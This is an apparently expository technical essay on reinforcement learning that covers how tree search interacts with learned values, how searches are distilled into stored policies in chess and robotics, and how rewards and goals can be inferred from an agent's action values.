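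Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, showed mathematically how search can disrupt learning. They studied policy iteration, in which an agent alternates between improving its policy using its current values and updating those values to match the improved policy. In their version, the improvement step is an exhaustive search h steps deep that uses the current state values v at the bottom of the tree.

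The natural way to update the values is to follow the search's choices for m steps, add up the discounted rewards and put the old value v of the final state at the end. If the largest error in v is e, the largest error after this update is at most

(γᵐ + γʰ) e

This factor can be greater than 1, and then the update may make the values worse. With one step of lookahead, h = 1, the update always shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The problem therefore comes from combining a deeper search with the old values.

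Their correction uses numbers that the search has already computed. A search h steps deep produces an improved value for each state one step below the root, based on the h − 1 steps of lookahead that remain. Efroni and colleagues put this improved value at the end of the m steps in place of v. The largest error after the update is then at most γʰe, whatever the value of m. For γ = 0.9, the worst-case factors are:

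| Search depth h | Natural update, m = 1 | Natural update, m = 10 | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The single-update guarantees require the policy and the values to be consistent, meaning that following the policy for one step must not lower the improved values. Efroni and colleagues prove that the corrected method converges in the long run even if the starting values don't meet this condition.

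They also construct a four-state problem in which the natural update does as badly as the bound allows. From the start, the agent can go up and then earn 1 at every step forever, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. Or it can go right, earn 1.9 once and arrive in a side state. There it can wait or move on to a dead end, and it earns nothing more either way. Suppose the agent currently values the side state at −10 and every other state at 0, so its largest error is 10.

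A search two steps deep finds that going up earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 within its horizon. Going right also earns 1.9, because the agent can then move on to the dead end, which has a value of 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going right. With m = 1, the natural update sets the value of the start to 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The true optimal value is 10, so the error has grown to 17.1.

The search chose to go right on the assumption that the agent would then leave the side state, but the update valued the side state as if the search had stopped there. The corrected update uses the search's value for the side state, which is 0, and sets the start's value to 1.9, leaving an error of 8.1.

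A factor above 1 allows the error to grow in one update but does not prove that learning fails. Efroni and colleagues say they did not prove that the natural method diverges, and it converged in their noise-free experiments. Those experiments used small grids with γ = 0.97, a reward of 1 in one random square and small random rewards elsewhere. With lookahead deeper than one step, the natural method needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls as the corrected one. The gap narrowed as m grew, because γᵐ shrinks. When they added random errors to the value updates, deeper search helped both methods but helped the corrected one more.

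They suggest that AlphaGo Zero could benefit from the same correction, since it learns from game results and does not use the value its search computes. This is less certain than the theorem, because a program that learns from complete games puts no old estimate at the end of its returns. That corresponds to a very large m, where the two methods become the same. The correction matters most for agents that learn from short stretches of experience, such as Q-learning agents. However, the theorem concerns updates to state values and does not cover SAVE's combination of losses.

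### The same mismatch in agents that plan with learned models

Recent evidence on this problem comes mostly from model predictive control, or MPC. An MPC agent plans a short sequence of actions in a model, carries out the first one and plans again from the next state. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent of this type, learns its model, an action-value function and a policy network. To act, it samples many action sequences, some from the policy network. It scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to a learned value for where the sequence ends, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. The planner chooses the actions, but the value function learns to estimate the return from following the policy network.

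Sikchi and colleagues had already named this problem "actor divergence" in LOOP. The network policy, or actor, tends to choose actions that the planner would not, so the agent gathers little experience of what happens after them, and the errors in their values persist. LOOP keeps the planner close to the actor by starting the planner's sampling partly from the actor's proposals and limiting the number of adjustments it makes. In a simulated walking task, this reduced the distance between the two policies, and without it the agent learned poorly.

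In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong the values in TD-MPC2 can become. They compared the learned values with the average return from 100 episodes in which the network policy acted without the planner.

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

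These figures show why a value function's error has to be stated relative to a particular policy. They measure how far the values exceed what the network policy earns. The planner usually earns more, so the same values would look less inflated against its returns.

Lin and colleagues use a small example to show that the errors can last because good planning protects the agent from their effects. An agent that looks one step ahead can start on either side of a graph with two end states, one of which it overvalues. When it starts on the left, its lookahead finds the best path, with a reward of 10, so it never visits the overvalued end state and never corrects the value. If it later starts on the right, the faulty value leads it to the worse end state. A greedy agent would have gone to the overvalued state early, received less reward than predicted and corrected the value.

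They also prove that a gap in performance implies a difference in behaviour. In at least one state, the probabilities that two policies give to some set of actions must differ by at least

(1 − γ)² × |difference in expected return| / (2 × largest reward)

With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and returns that differ by 4, the guaranteed minimum difference between the policies is only 0.02. This guarantee is weak, and its converse is false, since policies with equal returns can still behave differently.

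Their remedy is the reverse of LOOP's. They leave the planner unchanged and train the network policy to stay close to the actions that past planning produced, which takes fewer than ten extra lines of code. They argue that restricting the planner, as LOOP does, limits exploration. On 14 simulated humanoid tasks, the change more than doubled TD-MPC2's average performance by the end of training. On seven tasks from another set, the average improvement was slight.

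Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, training the network policy only to imitate the planner. Their agent, BMPC, learns state values for that network. In TD-MPC2, the network performed about as well as the planner at making a simple walking robot run, but far worse with a humanoid or a dog. In BMPC, the two performed nearly equally across a standard set of simulated control tasks. On seven of the hardest tasks, BMPC took 90,000 steps on average to reach 90% of its final reward, while TD-MPC2 took 360,000 to reach the same level.

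One experiment by Wang and colleagues tests whether a better network policy helps by giving the planner better proposals or better values. They first added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2 and used it only to guide the planner, while the values continued to describe the original policy. Performance did not improve. It did improve when they replaced the original policy altogether, so that the values described the imitating one. The comparison covered only two tasks, but it indicates that the improvement came from making the values describe a policy close to the one that acts.

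Lin and colleagues found something similar when they replaced their training objective with pure imitation. The agent performed nearly as well on the two tasks they tried. The two groups' agreement is encouraging, though both built on TD-MPC2 and tested on overlapping sets of simulated robots. All three methods also have a policy network whose values the agent can learn. A SAVE agent has no policy network, and the greedy policy serves in its place.

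### Whether only the acting policy deserves the name

An opponent of this view can reply that only one of the five rules chooses the agent's actual moves. The tree policy chooses moves in a simulator, and the target policy may never choose any. The greedy policy fails Sutton and Barto's test because it does not determine the behaviour of an agent that searches. The opponent would reserve the word "policy" for the rule that chooses the actual moves and call the others a search heuristic, a set of values and an assumption in the learning algorithm.

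As a proposal about words, this has few drawbacks, and people who follow it can describe every experiment above. It still leaves the agent with several policies, because the rule that acts changes with the settings. The chess network with 600 visits and the same network with 10,000 are two different acting policies. Dong and colleagues' camera-guided robot searched during training but not during testing. A program that runs short of time in a tournament may have to choose its remaining moves with only a few simulations or with its greedy policy, which had seemed to be only a component.

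Examining the other policies also explains failures that the acting policy hides. An engineer who saw TD-MPC2's planner control a simulated dog well might conclude that the agent had learned the task. But the network policy performs poorly on its own, which would reveal that something was wrong with the values. The tree policy is also worth examining when a search overlooks a good move. If it never sends a simulation down the right branch, the results contain no information about that branch, and no rule for choosing among them can make up for that.

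Another worry is that this view gives the agent too many policies. A rule that takes the action with the lowest learned value also maps states to actions, as does a soft-max at a temperature of 37. A reasonable limit is to count only the rules that the agent uses when it acts, searches or learns. This includes the soft-max at temperature 1 in SAVE's amortisation loss and excludes the rule that takes the lowest-valued action. The limit is imprecise, but it keeps the list short enough to be useful.

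The phrase "the agent's policy" has one natural meaning, the rule that its moves follow, if the agent has frozen weights, runs a fixed number of simulations, uses a fixed rule for the final choice, does not explore, and starts a new tree for every move. During training the phrase is ambiguous, because the policy that gathers the data, the policy being tested and the policy whose values the network is learning may all be different.

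## Whether a stored policy can take the place of the search

An engineer could record a search agent's choices over a long run and train a network to make the same choices without searching. If the network matched the search in every situation, having a policy and computing one would differ only in the computation required, since the network needs more for training and the search needs more at each decision. If the network sometimes chose differently, the strict view of policies would distinguish two agents that differ in behaviour as well as in design.

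In a small game, a table can store the move a deterministic search would choose in each position, so it can match the search exactly. This is harder when the problem is far too large for a table, because a network of practical size has to learn from examples that cover only a tiny part of the problem.

### Training a network to copy a search

Distillation means training one system to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger one. Guo, Singh and colleagues distilled a search in 2014, in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning*. A UCT search scored far higher on Atari games than the learned agents of the time but was much too slow for real-time play, so they used it to produce training data for a fast network, which outscored DQN.

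A network trained only to copy the search makes mistakes that lead it to situations missing from its examples, like the chess network described earlier that copied a search's visit counts. To try to fix this, Guo and colleagues let the partly trained network choose the actions in one version, while the search supplied the correct action for each screen it reached.

Anthony, Tian and Barber turned distillation into a cycle in 2017 with Expert Iteration, which they tested on the board game Hex. The network learns from the search and then guides the next search, as in AlphaZero's training. Improving the network also strengthens the search, so the network can improve for a long time without catching up to it. The cycle depends on the search finding something new. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* points out that the network learns little from searches that use little compute and mostly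 repeat its first preference.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of whether a stored policy can replace search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion scores took about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores.

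The largest network had 270 million parameters. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, so it follows the greedy policy of an action-value network. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the test appeared there, so memorization alone cannot explain the results.

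| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

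Without search, the transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. In the tournament, the engine it learned from was rated 412 points higher, which gives the transformer an expected score of about 9% against that engine.

The times complicate the idea that a stored policy saves computation. Leela with 400 simulations took about twice as long per position as the transformer and was 559 points stronger. A small network with a search can therefore play better than a large network without one while taking only a few more milliseconds. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in their training and in the information they receive about earlier moves.

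Ruoss and colleagues also compared three things a network could learn from Stockfish: the value of each move, the value of each position, and just the best move. They used a smaller network, with 9 million parameters. The ratings in the table are relative to the network that learned best moves.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
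|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Action values are the best training target only because they provide more examples. A position with 30 legal moves provides 30 action values but only one state value, and the advantage disappears when the number of examples is equal. The state-value network also gets some help from the rules of chess, because it has to try each legal move and evaluate the resulting position, which is a search one move deep.

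The network that learned best moves, the closest of the three to an ordinary policy network, stayed about 250 points behind even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone carries too little information, because it doesn't show whether the alternatives were disastrous or nearly as good. They expect that training on Stockfish's probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this.

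A search would catch several of the transformer's weaknesses. Its Lichess rating was 2299 against other programs, far below its rating against humans. The two groups of players may not be comparable, but chess masters who reviewed the games found that when the transformer lost to a program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited.

The network could also fail to finish a won game. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five got the same score. The network might move toward one checkmate, then toward another on the next turn, and make no progress. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, they confirmed the scores with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice. Stockfish chooses its moves by search, so the player still relied on search in completely won positions.

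Ruoss and colleagues report that Chessformer, a transformer from the Leela project, outperforms their own transformer without search, at a similar size and with less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which introduced Chessformer, shows a 240-million-parameter version finding the only drawing move in a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Network design therefore accounts for part of the remaining gap between the 270M transformer and Stockfish, but nobody has shown how much of that gap better designs could remove.

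### Distillation in robots and language models

More recent work often distils a search into a policy to improve the next search. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) trains a robot's policy on trees from earlier searches. Searches succeeded 32.3% of the time with a policy trained only on the steps of successful plans, and 52.8% of the time with one trained on every feasible step in the trees, including partial plans that made good progress before stopping. A policy that copies only the final plan therefore loses much of what the search found. Both figures measure the policy together with a search, so they don't show how well the robot would do without searching.

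*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses search to improve the data that a policy learns from. The method builds on PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that learns from complete attempts at a task. A limited sample of attempts may miss the rare good ones, so the search returns to promising points in earlier attempts and has the current policy continue differently from there.

Branching distorts the training data. If three continuations share a beginning, adding them together gives the later steps three times as much weight as the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues correct this by giving each continuation a weight of one third. In a test on a small language model, the relative error of the uncorrected gradient grew from 0.125 to 0.488 as they added continuations, up to 15. With the weights, the error stayed between 0.122 and 0.126.

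Lu and colleagues then tested the trained policies without search. On four language models from the Qwen3 family, average accuracy was 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO, for the same number of generated attempts. A stored policy can evidently learn some of what a search finds, though the gains are small. Because the comparison was with another training method, it does not show how much the policy failed to learn. In a separate test, they ran the search while answering questions. It found correct answers to more questions than independent sampling did with the same budget, and majority votes among its answers were more accurate.

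*Policy of Thoughts* (2026) trains a language model while it works on a single problem. The model searches a tree of possible reasoning steps, using a selection rule like AlphaZero's, and the method runs the resulting candidates to score them. If one gets a perfect score, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise the method trains a small set of added weights on the attempts, and the next search starts from the updated model. The stored policy can therefore change several times before the model answers, and neither the starting weights nor the search alone would be enough to predict the answer.

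### Problems whose best policies are hard to store

Chess experiments cannot show whether a larger network would close the remaining gap, but theory can show that in some problems the network would have to be impractically large. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an environment with very simple rules and a very complicated best policy.

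The state is a number between 0 and 1, written here in binary. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the whole part, which shifts every digit one place to the left and removes the first digit. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The reward is 1 if the first digit of the current state is 1 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for using action 1.

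At γ = 0.75, H is 4. From the state 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. Action 1 makes the fourth digit a 1, which will earn a reward when it reaches the front. The best policy is to take action 1 whenever digit H + 1 is 0, and action 0 otherwise.

This rule can be stated briefly, but its graph over the states alternates between the two actions in 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is more than two million at γ = 0.95. Standard neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a network with a fixed number of layers needs an enormous number of neurons to produce that many. Dong, Luo and Ma prove that for a policy made of straight pieces to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward, the number of pieces must grow exponentially with H.

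Search reduces what the agent has to store. If the agent looks k steps ahead and uses stored action values after that, it can act optimally with only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces in its Q-function. With H = 20 and k = 10, about 2,000 pieces are enough. But an exhaustive search must then evaluate around 1,000 action sequences at every decision.

A network of reasonable size can store a policy for this environment if it has about H layers, each doing the work of one planning step. The theorem therefore rules out shallow networks, but not a deep network that carries out something like the search internally. Dong, Luo and Ma tried deep networks of this kind and found them hard to train even on a toy problem.

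They also generated environments at random, to check that the problem was not peculiar to their construction. Each environment's rules had at most four pieces. With one method of generation, 8.6% of 1,000 environments had best policies with more than 100 pieces. With another, designed to make the effect more likely, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment, whose best policy had 765 pieces, a Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden neurons did not find a near-optimal policy after a million episodes. Adding three steps of lookahead with a learned model brought its performance close to optimal.

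The network's size alone may not explain that failure. By the paper's formula, a network with 16,384 hidden neurons can form more than 16,000 pieces. That is too few for the exact Q-function, which had about 40,000, but plenty for a rougher one whose greedy policy has 765 pieces. The network could probably have represented a good policy, but training did not find it.

Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker still. Four steps of lookahead clearly improved results on a simulated humanoid, but made little difference in simpler environments. Dong, Luo and Ma also looked for realistic tasks whose best Q-function was too complex for a large network, and found none. On several harder robot tasks, lookahead helped the agent learn from less data but gave no benefit once training had converged.

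#### Ranking the model, the policy and the values

Later papers measure a function's complexity by the size of the circuit needed to compute it. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a class of problems in which small circuits of fixed depth can compute the model, but circuits of fixed depth must be exponentially large to compute the best action values. However, these circuits have no operation for taking a majority vote among many inputs, which neural networks do easily. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) points out that a small network with a few layers can compute both the model and the values in those problems.

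Feng and Zhong give two examples that are hard for such networks. In one, the agent sees a logical formula with many variables. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables to true or false one at a time and receive 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The rules are easy to compute, but the best first action depends on whether any setting makes the formula true. This is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that always solves such problems in a reasonable time. The policy and the values are therefore both hard to compute, and search doesn't avoid the difficulty, because 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ possible settings.

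In their other example, the policy is easier to represent than the values. The agent sees a circuit of logic gates and chooses which gate to compute next. It earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A good policy is simple, since the agent can pick any gate whose inputs are ready. But the value of the starting state depends on what the circuit will output, and a network with few layers probably cannot work that out for a large circuit. Feng and Zhong conclude that the model may generally be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the values.

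An agent with action values can act well without search even if those values are inaccurate, as long as it ranks the actions in each state correctly. For example, a function that gives 1 to a gate whose inputs are ready and 0 to the others is a bad estimate of reward, but its greedy policy is perfect. An agent that searches has less room for error because it also compares values across states.

An expert's policy can also be harder to represent than its action values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs problems in which the values are easy to represent, but the expert sometimes uses a complicated rule to choose between two actions of equal value. A network has to learn this rule to copy the expert exactly. A network that learns the values can ignore it, because either action earns the same return when followed by the expert's play. This suggests that exact agreement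 with the search is sometimes a needlessly hard target for a stored policy.

In four simulated robot tasks, Feng and Zhong found the same order as in their theory. Networks approximated the model most accurately, then the policy, then the values. But the policy came from an agent that was itself a trained network, so a network was bound to be able to represent it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) applies the theory to language models and argues that estimating values may take more sequential reasoning than one pass through a shallow network allows. The depth experiments of Ruoss and colleagues fit this only loosely. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of the chess puzzles, against 55% for two layers and 41% for four, but 32 layers did no better than 16.

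### When the reward or the rules change

A network that matches a search perfectly may stop matching it after the task changes. In the earlier worked example, the searching agent changed its choice as soon as a programmer raised one reward, while the greedy agent did not.

The same example can show how long the greedy agent takes to catch up. Suppose training had first made all the stored values accurate: 0.4 for left, 0.2 for right, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the two actions in state y. The same change, from 0.1 to 0.9 for the first action in y, then makes going right the best choice.

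An agent that uses SAVE's search with an exploration constant of 2 detects the change within a single decision. After eight simulations, the average is 0.48 for right and 0.38 for left. With only five simulations, the agent would never try right, the action that had changed, and would keep choosing left.

An agent that acts on stored values can discover the new reward only by exploring. If it explores at random with ε = 0.1, it goes right in 5% of episodes and then takes the first action in y in 5% of those, so it receives the new reward about once in 400 episodes. With a step size of 0.1, receiving it once raises the stored value only from 0.1 to 0.18, still below the other action's 0.2. An engineer could instead run the search again and retrain the network on its new choices, but this requires a working search.

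An experiment by Ruoss and colleagues shows how a change to the game can weaken a stored policy. They entered their 9-million-parameter network in games of Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions but otherwise has almost the same rules. Its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. Part of the drop may reflect a different group of opponents, and the researchers did not test a search engine under the same conditions. A search engine would also lose some strength, because its evaluations come from ordinary chess, but it could still calculate the consequences of each move correctly.

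Search gives no such protection when the model is out of date. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes an agent called Dyna-Q that learns a model of a maze and uses simulated experience from it to improve its action values. After 3,000 steps, a shorter route to the goal opens up. Dyna-Q never used it, because its model still showed a wall there, and the more it planned, the less likely it was to explore there. A version that gave a bonus for trying actions it had not taken recently did find the shortcut. Dyna-Q plans in the background, but an agent that searched the same faulty model at each decision could miss the shortcut for the same reason. Adapting at once is therefore an advantage for agents when someone else keeps their simulator correct, as with the rules of a board game, but a much smaller one for agents that must learn about the change themselves.

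### Search inside a network

All of this assumes that an agent either searches or reads its choice from a network, but some networks search as part of their own computation. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) deliberately built one in *TreeQN and ATreeC*.

TreeQN replaces an ordinary action-value network. It turns the current screen into a list of numbers that represents the state. A learned function then predicts the list for the next state after each possible action, and the network applies the same function to each result, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, this gives 20 predicted states. Other learned functions estimate the rewards along the way and the values of the predicted states, and the network passes these estimates back up the tree to give one value for each action at the root.

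An ordinary search would pass back the highest value at each branching point. TreeQN uses an average that gives larger weights to larger values, so training can adjust every branch and not only the best one. For values of 0.8 and 0.2, it passes back about 0.59. Q-learning then trains the whole network at once, including the function that predicts the next state.

Farquhar and colleagues found that TreeQN outperformed a comparable Q-learning network on a box-pushing task and several Atari games, and that deeper trees often increased the advantage. They note that TreeQN also counts as a model-free method, because nothing forces its predicted states to resemble real ones. Performance improved when they trained the predicted rewards to match real rewards, but not when they tried to do the same for the predicted states.

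The second design, ATreeC, adds a softmax to the end of the tree and trains the result as a policy network. It is a stored policy by any strict definition, since one pass through learned weights gives a probability for every action. But each pass also works through a tree of possible futures, so ATreeC is a hard case for the view that an agent has a policy only if it doesn't search.

#### Planning that nobody built in

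Networks can also learn to plan without a built-in search tree. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can leave the player permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that was given no model or search routine. Its recurrent network passes information through the same layers several times before each move.

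Bush and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where the agent would later walk and where it would push each box. The probes succeeded, and the plans they read out became more accurate over successive passes. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to encode a different plan. The agent tended to follow the new plan, which showed that its choices depended on the plan encoded in its activity.

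Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reached a similar result in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024), where changing the activity that their probes had identified also changed the agent's later actions. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave the network more passes to compute. This stored policy does something like searching longer on harder puzzles.

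Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They replaced the network's activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position, and measured how much its choice of move changed. Replacing the activity for squares involved in the best move two turns later had an unusually large effect. A probe could also identify that later move 92% of the time in positions where the network had found a single best line. The network was using information about a future move to choose the current one. The tests covered selected puzzles and a few moves ahead, and they do not show that the network compares many alternative lines as a tree search does.

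Internal look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reads off the move that a Leela network would choose at each layer, and examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the solution appears in an earlier layer but the network outputs a different move. An ordinary tree search with 2,048 positions in the tree solved 99.1% of these puzzles when the network's usual output guided it, and 99.3% when the output of the second-last layer did. Across all the search budgets tried, 71 puzzles remained unsolved with the usual output and 38 with the earlier one.

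## What the values and the search say about the agent's goals

A policy, whether stored or computed by search, determines what the agent will do. People often also want to know the agent's goal, because it can help them predict the agent's behaviour when circumstances change. An agent's goal looks easier to infer if the agent searches over action values than if it has only a policy network. The values predict reward, and the search leaves a record of the futures the agent compared. Anyone who knows how the environment works can calculate a goal from the values, although the result needs careful interpretation.

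### The reward implied by action values

The Bellman optimality equation gives the action values that fit a reward. Rearranged, it gives the reward that fits a set of action values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next states s′, so the calculation requires the environment's dynamics. The formula returns the reward for which the learned values would be exactly right, which is the true expected reward for each step if the values contain no error. With γ below 1, each reward function has only one set of optimal action values, so the greedy policy is always optimal for the reward its own values imply, even if it performs badly on the true reward.

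In the earlier worked example, the discount is 1 and every episode ends after two steps. The formula gives:

| Action | Learned value | Best learned value afterwards | Implied reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in s | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right, in s | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| First action in x | 0.4 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second action in x | 0.3 | None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First action in y | 0.8 | None | 0.8 | 0.1 |
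| Second action in y | 0.2 | None | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The values in the table fit two descriptions of the agent. Taken literally, they describe an agent that likes going left, dislikes going right and strongly likes the first action in y. It is at least as natural to say that the agent has no such preferences and that its estimates contain errors.

On average, the error in a Q-learning update equals this discrepancy, the true reward minus the implied one. For going left, the error is 0 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Each update to a table entry therefore moves that step's implied reward towards the true reward, although it may disturb the implied rewards of earlier steps.

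Small errors in the values can produce large errors in the implied reward, because the formula subtracts one big number from another. If every value is within e of the truth, an implied reward can be wrong by as much as (1 + γ)e. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that returns can reach 10. Values accurate to within 0.1, which is 1% of that range, can imply rewards that are wrong by 0.19 per step. In a game that gives no reward until the end, most of the rewards implied for earlier steps could be noise.

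The formula also assumes that the agent will act greedily afterwards. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use a version for agents that value variety in their choices, replacing the maximum with

Vπ(s′) = E[ Q(s′, a′) − ln π(a′|s′) ]

where the expectation is over the actions a′ that the policy π takes. They prove that, for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function and each reward function to one Q-function. With soft-max choices at temperature 1, the worked example gives V(x) = 1.044 and V(y) = 1.237. The implied rewards for left and right are then −0.44 and −0.74. Left has gone from a positive reward to a negative one with no change to the learned values. The greedy version suits a SAVE agent better because its Q-learning loss assumes greedy choices, but an observer who didn't know how the agent had learned would not know which version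 to use.

Garg and colleagues' method learns a Q-function from an expert's recorded behaviour without seeing any rewards. They write that the Q-function "implicitly defines both a reward and policy". The rewards they recovered had a high positive correlation with the true ones. Behaviour alone didn't determine these rewards, because many rewards would explain the same behaviour and the method adds a penalty that selects one of them.

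### How much a policy leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much each kind of information narrows down the reward, assuming unlimited data and known dynamics.

| What the observer knows | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| The action values | How the reward for an action is divided among its possible next states |
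| A soft-max policy and its temperature | That division, and potential shaping |
| Which actions are optimal in each state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |

The ambiguity in the first row exists only if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each state gives the same action values as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, because the average is the same. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the action values determine it.

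Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to states where the episode has ended. The additions cancel along a path, so they don't change which actions are best. In the worked example, adding 1 to both learned values in x corresponds to Φ(x) = −1. The implied reward for going left falls from 0.2 to −0.8, and the two rewards in x rise to 1.4 and 1.3. The soft-max probabilities stay the same in every state, so nobody could detect the change by watching an agent that acted directly on them.

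The optimal actions alone constrain the agent's rewards far less than the values and the search do. If an agent goes left and then takes the first action in x, the reward for that second step could be 0.4 or 400.

Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. Their dynamic discrete choice models treat the randomness in a person's choices as changes of taste that the researcher can't see. Machine-learning researchers often attribute the randomness to a bonus for variety instead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the standard forms of the two models produce identical data, so researchers can't tell from recorded choices which explanation is correct.

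A standard remedy in economics is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state, which lets the researcher turn relative preferences into actual values. Suppose an agent with soft-max choices at temperature 1 can always quit for a reward of 0, and quits 10% of the time in some state. The value of quitting is V + ln 0.1, and it must equal 0, so V is about 2.30. An action that the agent takes 60% of the time then has a value of 2.30 + ln 0.6, or about 1.79. If the known action leads to further states instead of ending the episode, the researcher has to solve a set of equations linking the states, which has a single solution when γ is below 1.

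Even complete knowledge of the action values may be of little help in inferring an agent's goals if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the next state, a reward function that fits the old action values perfectly can imply almost anything for actions whose effects have changed. Suppose the action in the example with two equally likely next states now always leads to the first. The reward function that gave 1 in both cases still gives 1, while the other gives 2. An agent whose simulator scores each next state separately keeps this distinction, but its action values lose it because they average over the next states.

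### How the goal shifts with search depth

Adding a search changes the goal that best describes the agent. Suppose the agent examines every possibility exactly h steps ahead, adds up the rewards r_M that its model predicts, and uses the highest learned action value for each state at the edge. Those learned values are optimal for the implied reward, r_Q. The agent therefore chooses the first action of a plan that maximises

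E[ r_M for steps 1 to h + r_Q for every later step ]

with each reward discounted as usual. This is a derivation and not an experimental finding. It assumes an exhaustive search, the same dynamics in the model as in the calculation of r_Q, and either a discount below 1 or episodes that are sure to end. MCTS is not exhaustive, so it fits the description only loosely.

With no search, the agent pursues the implied reward. As the depth grows, it comes closer to pursuing the reward in its model. The worked example goes through both stages in two steps:

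| Search depth | Total for the best plan starting left | Total for the best plan starting right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | Left |
| 1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | Right |
| 2 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | Left |

At depth 1, the search has removed the implied penalty for going right but still assigns a reward of 0.8 to the first action in y. The agent goes right to get that reward, which doesn't exist. When it reaches y, the same one-step search finds the true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent takes the second action. It has abandoned its plan without learning anything new or changing its weights. This happens because the boundary between true and implied rewards moves forward with the agent, so the first action in y counts for 0.8 until the agent reaches y and 0.1 once it is there.

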